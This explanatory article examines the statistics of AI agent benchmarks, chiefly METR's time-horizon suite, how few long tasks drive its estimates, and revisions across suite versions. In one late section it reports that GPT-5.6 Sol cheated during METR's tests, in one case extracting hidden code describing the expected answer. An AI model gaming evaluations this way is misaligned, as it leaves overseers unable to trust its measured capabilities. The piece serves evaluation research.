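Showing that two agents change places takes many runs. ScienceFlow's medal rate on the full MLE-bench has a standard error of 1.2 points after three runs. If both agents had errors of that size, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.7 points, so each lead would have to be at least 3.3 points to be statistically significant. To confirm leads of two points, researchers would need about nine runs of each agent. At the standard 24 hours and one GPU per competition, that is 16,200 GPU hours per agent for a single time limit.

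Researchers can save some of this by grading snapshots from the long runs, as Chan and colleagues did every hour. But a snapshot after four hours can differ from the result of a run with a four-hour limit, because an agent told it has a whole day may use the first few hours for a large training run that it would never start with only four. This hardly mattered in 2024, when agents rarely accounted for how long their code would take. ScienceFlow's controller does account for the remaining time, so the system's four-hour figure may understate what it could do with a four-hour limit.

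Snapshots can also make an agent look better than it is. *ScienceFlow* counts a competition in its medal curve from the moment the agent first reaches a medal, so the curve can never fall. Chan and colleagues graded whichever solution AIDE preferred at each hour, so their curve could fall if AIDE came to prefer a worse one. If a study used the first method for one agent and the second for another, the first agent could appear to pull ahead over time only because its later switches to worse solutions weren't counted.

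Two budgets are enough to show that the order changed, but not at what budget it changed. If agent A leads at two hours and agent B at 24, the crossover could be anywhere in between. Limits that double each time, such as two, four, eight, 16 and 32 hours, would locate it to within a factor of two if the leads on either side are clear. Researchers should choose these limits before they see the results, because ten agents make 45 pairs, and some will cross by chance at one limit or another.

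The repeated runs also need to cover enough different tasks. The small standard errors on PaperBench show that o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would probably change places again if someone repeated the experiment on the same 20 papers, but not whether they would on 20 others. To estimate that, researchers would need to calculate the difference between the models' scores on each paper and see how much it varies.

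## What happens when a suite has few long tasks from few fields?

METR summarizes each model's results on its time-horizon suite as a single length of time, and people use how that length grows to forecast AI progress. Field, difficulty and task length are hard to separate in this suite because the tasks that take people seconds come from different collections than those that take hours. In 2025, the leading models' results depended heavily on a few tasks, many of them from two fields. By the middle of 2026, the suite was nearly too easy to measure the best models.

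### Three collections of tasks

Kwa and colleagues put the original suite together from three collections.

| Collection | Tasks | Time a person needs | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps in a software developer's work |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity |
| RE-Bench | 7 | Fixed at 8 hours | Machine learning research engineering |

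One three-second task is to pick the shell script out of four files. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to write GPU code that makes a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster. METR made the shortest tasks so that it could also measure models from before 2023, such as GPT-2, which had a horizon of about two seconds.

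The kind of work therefore changes with task length. A model that gets better only at machine learning engineering will improve mainly on the long tasks, so its time horizon will grow as if it had become better at long tasks in general.

### From successes to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues assume that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer for people. For a task that takes a person time t, the chance is

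p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

which is the same as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The slope β determines how quickly success falls off around that point. The estimates of h and β are the values that best fit the model's successes and failures on all the tasks.

Suppose a model has a horizon h of two hours and a slope β of 1. It should succeed on 80 percent of 30-minute tasks, 50 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. If the slope were 0.5 instead, those figures would be 67, 50 and 33 percent. The task length at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is 30 minutes with the steeper slope and 7.5 minutes with the shallower one.

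A model succeeds in about half its attempts at tasks near its horizon, but its success rate varies widely from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon therefore depends on which tasks of that length the curators included.

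### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

In 2025, the time horizons of the leading models grew from about one hour to more than four. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that only 14 tasks in the original suite were between one and four hours long. It argues that this is far too few to support the conclusions people drew about when advanced AI will arrive, which companies are ahead and where to invest.

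The formula shows roughly how much one task affects the horizon. If the slope is fixed and all tasks have the same weight, the best-fitting horizon is the one at which the expected and actual numbers of successes are equal. The range from one hour to four covers two doublings, with about seven tasks in each. If tasks were spaced this way throughout the suite, each additional success would lengthen the horizon by about 10 percent (2^(1/7) = 1.10). Solving one more task each month would then be enough to match a trend of doubling every seven months.

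A single lucky success therefore matters less than the essay suggests, but a handful of successes in one field could account for most of a doubling in a model's time horizon. Many of the HCAST tasks of about this length are cybersecurity contests or problems in training machine learning models. The task descriptions are public, so a company could train its model on similar problems and raise its horizon without making the model better at long tasks in other fields. The author doesn't accuse anyone of doing this to look good on METR's chart. But companies have other reasons to improve their models at these skills, and that is enough to make the suite a poor guide to how well the models do work that companies aren't concentrating on.

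A few tasks can change a model's estimated horizon a lot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, succeeded on about 60 percent of tasks between one and two hours long, but its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes. It solved none of the tasks between two and four hours long, and those failures lowered the fitted curve so that it crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length. If the horizon were instead set at the start of the first group of tasks where the model succeeded less than half the time, it would be two hours.

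Only six tasks were between two and four hours long, and most of them were cybersecurity contests. The author suspects that Anthropic had held back on cybersecurity training because the skills can be used for harm, but the essay offers no evidence about how Anthropic trained the model. Chance is another possible explanation. If each of the six tasks independently had a 30 percent chance of being within the model's ability, the model would fail all six about 12 percent of the time. One commenter thought the charts for some other models might show a similar collapse above two hours, which would count against an explanation specific to Anthropic.

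### What METR's staff replied

The essay also argues that the steady exponential trend follows almost automatically from choosing a logistic curve. The author obtained a similar trend using only each model's overall accuracy and a fixed slope of 0.7, without looking at which tasks the models had solved.

A METR employee, speaking personally, replied in the comments with a deliberately crude alternative to the logistic curve. Some of the fits were bad and the error bars became huge, but the trend was still exponential. The employee attributed this to the tasks being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale of human time, while the models' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate. Another commenter estimated each horizon only from tasks of similar length and found much the same trend, with wider error bars.

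These checks answer the objection to the curve, but the logarithmic scale still strongly affects how progress looks. A commenter noted that Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 75 percent on the suite and GPT-5 about 70 percent, although Opus 4.5's horizon was twice as long. How big an improvement that is depends on how well human time measures difficulty for models.

The evidence is mixed on how well the time humans need for a task predicts its difficulty for models. Across the whole suite, human time explained 83 percent of the variation in the models' average success rates. When a commenter used an AI model to redo the analysis without the 66 very short tasks, the slope hardly changed but the share fell to 51 percent. A METR researcher correctly replied that the share always falls when the range of lengths is narrower. The lower share still means that tasks of similar length differ a lot in how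 hard they are for models, so the choice of tasks matters.

Kwa and colleagues have a good reason to trust the trend more than any single horizon. If the curators happen to pick easy tasks, every model's horizon will be too long, but as long as all the horizons are wrong by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same.

This defence works less well if the error is larger for long tasks than for short ones. The suite's task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. If the longest tasks were rated at twice their true length, only one of those 13 doublings would come from the error. But in a year when horizons grew from one hour to four, or two doublings, the same error could account for half of the apparent growth. In January 2026, one of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), passed on a colleague's warning about this. Tom Cunningham had pointed out that most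 of the longer tasks had no measured human times, so METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

The same author accepts the criticism about the number of tasks. He writes that around 170 tasks were enough at first, but the lack of tasks longer than two hours was becoming a problem. He has "no idea" whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He also reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires viewing a screen and using a mouse, partly because models have poor vision. That difference between fields is far larger than the difference between any two leading models on METR's chart.

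### The same method on SWE-bench Verified

Kwa and colleagues also applied their formula to SWE-bench Verified, using the annotators' time estimates as the human completion times. For models from 2024, the horizon doubled every 143 days on METR's own tasks and about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. At those rates, it would grow about sixfold in a year on METR's tasks and about 37-fold on SWE-bench Verified.

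The annotators seem to have underestimated mainly the easy problems, which could explain the whole difference. Suppose the best model's true horizon rises from 10 to 40 minutes in 286 days, or two doublings of 143 days each. If the annotators rate the easy problems at a quarter of their true length, the horizon will appear to rise from 2.5 to 40 minutes. That is four doublings, or one every 71.5 days. METR found errors of this size on some of the easy problems it checked, but it checked only a few, so the different kinds of task may also have contributed.

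### Time Horizon 1.1

METR (2026) released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January. It added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 tasks and changed the description or human time of another 53. The horizons in the table are in minutes.

| | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
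| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| Horizon of GPT-4, first version | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Horizon of GPT-4, later version | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Horizon of o3 | 94 | 121 |
| Horizon of GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

The models in the table rank in the same order on both suites, but the gaps between them change. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times as long as GPT-5's on the original suite and 1.5 times as long on the new one. The later version of GPT-4 had a clear lead over the first version on the original suite, but that lead almost disappeared on the new one.

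The doubling time since 2023 also shortened by about a fifth, because the older models' horizons fell while the newer ones' rose. At the same time, METR changed the software it uses to run the tests, but its comparisons suggest that the new tasks and random variation mattered more. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them. The doubling time since 2019 stayed the same partly because METR reused the old results for pre-2023 models.

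METR had tested the original trend for this kind of uncertainty, and the new doubling time lies within the range it had given. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the range allows for an entirely new set of tasks, while the two suites share most of their tasks.

The added long tasks made the newest results more precise. The upper end of the range for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon on the original suite to 2.3 times on the new one. But for 26 of the 31 longest tasks, nobody had recorded a usable human time, so METR relied on estimates. According to an analysis METR (2026) published in March, four out of five such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task rated at 16 hours could easily take anywhere from 4 to 64 hours.

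Errors of this kind probably make the best models look better than they are. METR is more likely to have overestimated the length of the tasks it rated longest, just as the highest exam scores partly reflect luck. METR's rough correction would shorten the leading models' horizons by about 30 percent, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

METR also introduces an error in the other direction by leaving out people who failed at a task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a LessWrong author, found that including them would lengthen horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent however the human times were adjusted. But the author kept METR's tasks, and Time Horizon 1.1 had already shown that changing the tasks can have a larger effect. The author also couldn't check whether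 METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, which would make those tasks look too short.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked instead at whether difficulty for models rises evenly with the time a task takes people. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, he found that longer tasks are harder, except between about two and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly changes. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models' horizons passed through most of the two-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 at the end of 2024, so part of the growth in those years may reflect less improvement than it seems to.

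### Claude Opus 4.6 and four RE-Bench tasks

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2. The uncertainty range was 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so little was left to show the limit of its ability.

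METR's March analysis shows that the result depended on few tasks. The suite's 228 tasks include 34 public ones, among them all five remaining RE-Bench tasks. Removing the public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, but changes most other models' horizons by only 5 to 10 percent. If GPT-5.2's horizon also changes that little, most of Opus 4.6's lead disappears.

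Almost all of the difference comes from four RE-Bench tasks, on which Opus 4.5 succeeded in about 25 percent of its runs and Opus 4.6 in about 97 percent. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. Opus 4.6 seems especially good at optimisation problems, in which an agent improves a program or model step by step. Because every RE-Bench task counts as eight hours long, this strength in one kind of machine learning work made its measured horizon for the whole suite much longer.

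Short tasks can distort the horizon too. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, another critical essay, notes that 82 of the tasks take people less than four minutes and argues that they add almost no information about Opus 4.6, which succeeds on 98 percent of them. Yet when METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though a model with those results would be strictly better.

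The curve's slope explains this. With a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 1, the formula predicts only about one failure in 700 on one-minute tasks. If the model fails more often than that, perhaps because of careless mistakes, the fitted curve becomes shallower. There are few failures on very long tasks to keep the curve low at that end, so the point where it crosses 50 percent moves towards longer tasks. A slope of about 0.6 roughly fits Opus 4.6 and predicts one failure in 50 on one-minute tasks.

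On 3 March, METR also corrected a mistake that had made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, so the figures METR published in January for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are somewhat too high. METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

### Above 16 hours

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite, which has no tasks longer than 30 hours. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually solves and longer ones that it usually fails. If a model solved every task, the formula would give it an infinite horizon.

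The limit caused a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) tested the model in June and found that it cheated more than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depends on how METR counts the attempts in which it cheated.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
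|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several long tasks, which is why the middle range is so wide. METR usually counts such attempts as failures, but it doesn't consider any of the three numbers reliable. With many more long tasks, the result would probably have depended less on the disputed attempts.

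METR returned to the problem on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents new evidence on public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The longer tasks should help estimate the time horizons of models that solve nearly everything in Time Horizon 1.1. But the lengths of these tasks are estimates, so measured human times are still scarce.

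METR also added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to assess philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. In another, they had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers found none of them useful. Despite this floor effect, the task showed a weakness that automatically scored tasks would not have shown.
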